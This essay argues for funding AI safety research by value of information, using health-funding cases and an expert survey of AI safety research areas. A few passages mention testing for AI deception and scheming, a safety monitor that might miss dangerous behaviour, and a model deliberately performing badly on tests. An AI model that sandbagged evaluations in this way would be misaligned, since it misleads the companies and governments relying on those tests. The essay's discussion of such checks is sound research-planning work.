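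If each study costs the equivalent of 5 units, the study of Z has a net value of 8 and the study of X has a net value of −2. The foundation should fund the study of Z, even though its advisers all agree about Z and are split over X.

### What should raise a question's weight

Each value in the table is the chance that the study changes the foundation's choice, multiplied by the average gain when it does. The study of Z has a 50% chance of moving the foundation from C to A, which would then be worth 26 more than C. The study of X also has a 50% chance of changing the choice, but the gain is only 6. A question therefore deserves more weight when its answer is more likely to change a choice and when the change would bring a larger gain.

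A question also deserves more weight if research can go a long way toward settling it. A perfect answer to X would be worth 15, but the study that is right 70% of the time is worth only a fifth of that. If it were right 62.5% of the time or less, it would be worth nothing, because C would be at least as good as A even after a yes. The study of X would have to be right 95% of the time to be worth as much as the study of Z. So a large but unreliable study of a famous dispute can easily be worth less than a reliable study of a less exciting question.

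Delay can make a study not worth paying for. If each year of waiting reduces the benefit of every project by a tenth, waiting one year for the study of Z leaves the foundation with an average of 74.7, which is still better than the 70 it would get by choosing C now. If the study takes two years, the average falls to 67.2, so the foundation should choose C now. The study of X isn't worth even a one-year wait.

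People may also ignore a study's results. *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021) reduces the study's value to account for this. If the foundation's board has a 50% chance of sticking with C even after a bad result, the study of Z is worth 6.5 instead of 13, and its net value falls from 8 to 1.5. Before commissioning a study, a funder could ask the board what it would do after each possible result.

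These calculations don't use the spread between experts' estimates. The study would still be worth 3 if all the foundation's advisers had given X a 50% chance, instead of half saying 80% and half saying 20%. Spread is at most a clue that an answer might change the choice, because when estimates lie far apart, the pooled probability can't be close to 0% or 100%, and some advisers may prefer a different project from others. A unanimous estimate of 50% gives the same clue. Neither set of estimates shows how much the foundation would gain by switching projects, or whether a study can find the answer in time.

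### How health research funders have tried this

Health funders have faced the same problem for decades. In *Value of Information: A Tool to Improve Research Prioritization and Reduce Waste*, Minelli and Baio (2015) report that funders mostly set priorities by consensus among experts, decision-makers and other interested parties. Some have tried simpler rules, such as favoring the diseases that do the most harm or the treatments that doctors disagree about.

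*Priority setting for research in health care* (Philips, Claxton and colleagues, 2006) explains why the amount of harm a disease causes is a poor guide to research priorities. A study is useful only if it informs a specific treatment choice for specific patients, and there may be no such study worth doing for a terrible disease. Disagreement among doctors can also mislead. Minelli and Baio point out that doctors may treat patients differently because some haven't adopted what research has already shown, and more research won't fix that. Both objections apply to AI, where a funder might rank risks by severity or questions by how much experts disagree about them.

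*Rapid assessment of the need for evidence*, by Glynn, Gc and colleagues, describes how applicants used the calculation to seek funding from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research for a trial of shoulder rehabilitation. About 9,000 people a year have surgery for torn shoulder tendons. Standard care keeps the arm in a sling for four weeks, while the alternative lets patients take the sling off and start moving when they feel able. In a small pilot trial, patients who moved early scored 5.5 points better on a 100-point scale of pain and disability. The 95% interval ran from 19.8 points better to 8.7 points worse, which left a 22% chance that early movement was the worse choice.

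Averaged over all the possibilities, patients lose just under one point each from the risk of choosing wrongly, or 8,584 points a year in total. The applicants assumed the answer would stay useful for 20 years. Knowing it immediately would save 123,467 points, with future benefits discounted at 3.5% a year. But the trial's results would take 4.5 years, which cuts the figure to 87,727. The trial would cost £1.8 million, which is about £21 per point, or roughly £4,500 for each extra year of life in full health. At the time, the UK's usual limit for a treatment was £20,000 to £30,000 per such year.

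The institute funded the trial, though not necessarily because of the calculation. The £21 figure is a best case because it assumes that the trial will settle the question completely. The applicants also calculated that if early movement had drawbacks that only a 5-point improvement could justify, the choice would be close to a toss-up, and the answer would be worth nearly three times as much.

### How often funders follow the numbers

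In the best-documented cases, seeing the numbers changed decisions very little. Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004), in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, tested the method in the UK National Health Service's research program, on topics such as screening for an eye disease and manual therapy for asthma. The analyses met the program's deadlines and took about six weeks of a researcher's time per topic. The committees found the results "interesting and potentially useful", according to a later review, but made the same decisions.

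*Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reports the same result at SWOG, a US network that runs cancer trials. SWOG's executive committee scored nine proposals, saw an estimate of each one's value, and scored them again. The committee changed its scores for eight proposals but did not change any decision to approve or reject.

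The proposal with the highest estimated value, about $16.4 billion, had the worst score before the committee saw the estimate, and its score didn't change afterward. It finished with the same score as the proposal with the lowest estimated value, −$2.1 billion. The committee may have had good reasons for this, since its members cared a lot about whether a trial was feasible. They also had grounds to distrust some of the estimates, because high drug prices pushed several below zero. Researchers complained that this penalized them for costs they couldn't control.

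Half of the committee members who answered a survey said the estimates helped, and 42% supported adding them to the process. The team had cut the work from several months to less than a week, according to PCORI, which funded the project, so time wasn't the main obstacle. Carlson and colleagues think the barriers are more cultural than technical. That seems partly right, but their experts also had trouble saying how uncertain they were, which the calculation requires.

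Other funders have left the method out altogether. *Embedding stakeholder preferences in setting priorities for health research*, which describes an Australian tool for scoring proposals, excludes it from the main criteria partly because few people have the expertise or know the concepts. Minelli and Baio found that regulators deciding which treatments to pay for had adopted it much more than research funders had.

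### How AI research agendas set their weights

The most detailed ranking of AI safety research is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Expert Survey*. The team invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 rated at least one of 105 areas. For each area they assessed, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses). The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied the two averages, for a maximum score of 25.

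| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and similar behavior | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 75 | Which solutions training methods tend to favor | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
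| 76 | How a model's error changes as training adjusts it | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Several of these scores come from three or four raters. If one rater had given the top area a 3 for importance instead of a 5, it would have come sixth. The team reasonably advises readers to treat the results as directional. The difference between the top and bottom of the list is probably meaningful, but the order within the top ten may not be.

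The team measured agreement by the variance of the ratings. The variance was lowest, at 0.29, for detecting abilities that a model has but doesn't show in tests, which 16 people rated. It was highest, at 2.80, for building AI systems whose safety developers can verify. The five areas with the most agreement were all among the 15 most promising, partly because a high average rating limits the variance. Ratings that average 4.5 on a five-point scale can have a variance of at most about 1.75, because there is little room above the average, while ratings that average 3 can have a variance of about 4.

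Multiplying averages also hides disagreement. If half the raters give an area 5 on both questions and the other half give it 1 on both, it scores 3 × 3 = 9, the same as an area that everyone rates 3 on both.

Nobody asked the raters whether results would change a decision. This omission matters less for research that develops a safeguard, since raters judged importance on the assumption that someone would put the solution into practice. But six of the top ten areas are about testing for dangerous abilities. A test reduces harm only if somebody delays a release or adds protection after a bad result, and a testing area could get a very high score even if companies would release the model anyway.

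The team also left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people rated them. One was testing AI systems' ability to automate AI research. By October 2026, whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy depended on closely related measurements. The team had expected rankings to go out of date and suggested a survey that people could update continuously.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, relies on reviewers' overall judgment instead of a formula in its 2026 call for proposals. Reviewers consider, among other things, a project's scientific quality, its potential impact and its fit with the organization's research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). On impact, they look for a plausible argument that the project will "meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI systems". Experts from universities, companies and nonprofits informed the agenda,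 so their views influence both the choice of topics and the assessment of fit. The organization still accepts proposals that don't match a listed question if they clearly serve the same scientific aim.

These criteria don't include effects on decisions either, though they come closer. According to a copy of the call on the grants website Granted AI, weak proposals often fail to state what would happen if the project succeeds and what people would learn if it fails. Also asking who would act differently after each result would turn this into a test of decision relevance.

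Sarma and colleagues advise funders to support research that reduces decision-relevant uncertainty. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, made a similar point about forecasting at a conference in June. He said researchers often start from the literature but should start from questions policymakers care about (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

A government funder could try this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Analyzing the shortlist would take one person about 12 years at six weeks per proposal, or about two years at the speed of the American cancer project, which a program with £27 million to spend could afford. Finding believable inputs would be harder, because most questions in alignment research have no equivalent of a pilot trial or a patient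 count.

### Adoption, open questions and checks

Money for AI safety can pay for putting into practice what experts already agree on, for answering questions that affect which option to choose, or for checking agreed claims where an error would be harmful. An agenda that lists only research topics tends to leave out putting agreed measures into practice, and one that concentrates on contested questions will probably leave out the checks.

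Carrying out agreed measures can be very valuable even when studying them further is worth nothing, but researchers may keep studying them anyway. Trial Forge publishes guidance on whether to keep studying ways of running clinical trials. It found that its five criteria were unlikely to lead anyone to decide against another study, so the 2026 *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* adds a sixth, based on the value of information. In AI, the Singapore Consensus's advice suggests that adoption should come before further research in child safety, where the main problem is getting companies to adopt common standards.

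Most of the disputes about automated research, alignment and verification between countries concern questions whose answers would help someone choose between options. The value of working on these questions depends on a decision that someone has yet to make.

Checks are easy to neglect because people expect them to confirm what they already believe. Suppose a company's engineers are 95% sure that a monitor will catch dangerous behavior by a new AI system. The company would earn $10 million from releasing the system if they are right and lose $100 million if they are wrong. Its expected profit is $4.5 million, so it will release the system. An independent team offers to check the monitor. The team would find a real flaw 80% of the time and raise a false alarm about a sound monitor 5% of the time.

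If the team raises an alarm, the chance of a flaw rises from 5% to about 46%, and the company should cancel the release. With the check, the company can expect to earn about $8 million, which is about $3.5 million more than without it. If a failure would cost only $10 million, the check would be worth nothing, because the company should release the system even after an alarm. The engineers are equally sure in both cases, and the check's value differs because the company would lose less from a failure in the second.

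Medicine offers some evidence that negative results are useful. In SWOG's *Study Shows Impact of NCI Cancer Trials*, 35 of the 82 trials that influenced cancer care (43%) had negative findings. A trial can therefore change what doctors do without finding a better treatment. The 43% doesn't estimate how often agreed claims are false, because the claims tested may not have been generally agreed on.

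The claim that tests reveal what an AI model can do deserves checking. Companies and governments could all rely on it when they decide whether a release is safe, and a model that deliberately performs badly on tests would mislead all of them. Detecting hidden abilities, the area with the most agreement in the *Expert Survey*, largely checks this claim, so experts can agree that one of their own working assumptions needs testing.

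### What should move money between them

The best division of the budget keeps changing because the value of the next grant changes. Suppose the first $1 million spent on getting companies to adopt a proven safeguard prevents $6 million of harm, the second prevents $4 million, and the third prevents $2 million, because the most willing companies adopt it first. Suppose also that a study showing which of two policies is better is worth $5 million, a check of an agreed claim is worth $3 million, and each costs $1 million. A foundation with $3 million should pay for two rounds of adoption and the study.

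If two more agencies turn out to rely on the same claim, with as much at stake, the check is worth $9 million and should come first. Philips and colleagues make the equivalent point about medical evidence, which can inform every patient's treatment once it exists. A check is also more worthwhile if the evidence for the claim comes from a single test or company, or if nobody can undo a mistake. If the safeguard depends on the claim, the foundation should usually do the check before it pays anyone to adopt the safeguard.

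Funders should move money toward an open question when a decision is approaching, the best options seem about equally good and a good enough study can finish in time. They should move it away if the study falls behind schedule or somebody finds an action that works well whatever the answer. If companies already know what works and still don't do it, funders should pay for efforts to get it adopted, or to find out what is stopping them. Claxton and colleagues asked in 2004 for a method that would compare further research directly with efforts to change medical practice. An AI funder needs the same comparison, and it can't make one if its research and policy teams never compete for the same money.

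### Are the scores only guesses?

Many of the inputs would be guesses, especially for AI. The ratings funders use now are guesses too, but a calculation shows which guess matters. In the funder example, a study of Z that is right more than about 63% of the time is worth more than the study of X, so the foundation doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 75% or 85%.

A funder should worry much more about the payoffs. If Project C's success were worth 80 instead of 130, the study of Z would be worth only 3 and the study of X 8.5. The health studies are similarly sensitive. For a group of heart drugs, Philips and colleagues estimated the value of perfect information at about £20 million, but it ranged from £11 million to £36 million depending on how long the drugs stayed in use and how much the health service would pay for a year of healthy life. A funder should publish a range like this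 and treat two proposals as tied if their order changes within it.

Applicants have a reason to guess high. The American cancer team reduced this problem by asking everyone on the relevant disease committee, not just those seeking funding, and by showing them results from past trials. AI funders could already ask people besides the applicants, but to show them past results, they would have to start recording what applicants predicted and what happened.

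### Benefits that are hard to measure

A funder who scores proposals by their measurable effects may underfund work whose effects are hard to measure, because leaving out something important can make a very good study look only decent. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)*, a recent British analysis of testing people for penicillin allergy, estimated the net value of a proposed trial at £17.2 million if it recorded only clinical outcomes and £241.5 million if it also recorded costs and patients' quality of life.

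Some benefits of AI research, such as greater trust between two governments that work on a joint project, are harder to measure than quality of life. A funder can still ask how large the missing benefit would have to be to change the ranking. In the funder example, a study of X that cost as much as the study of Z would need more than 10 extra units of benefit to rank above it. Reviewers might be able to judge whether a benefit that large is plausible even if they can't give it a number.

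Weighting questions by the number of people affected can also be unfair. Cancer researchers objected that studies of rare cancers would always score poorly on estimates for the whole population, so Carlson and colleagues added an estimate per patient. The choice between these figures depends partly on values, and a funder should say which it used.

### Basic research

The objection from basic research is the hardest to answer, because nobody can list the decisions that an unexpected discovery will affect. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* separates basic science from research meant to inform spending in the near term, and value-of-information analysis suits the second kind much better. The low scores for theory in the *Expert Survey* should carry little weight here, because raters considered what $10 million could achieve in two years, and few theorists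 would promise much with that budget and deadline.

It makes sense to reserve part of the budget for basic research and judge it by scientific quality and the researchers' past work. But almost any basic project could have an unforeseen benefit, so that possibility doesn't help a funder choose among projects or decide how large the reserve should be. The size depends partly on timing. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting immediately and favoring work that people can finish quickly, in case the shortest timelines are right. A funder who expects the most important decisions within five years should probably reserve less than one who expects them in thirty. The first funder should still reserve something, since a new method could give everyone a better option than any now on the list.
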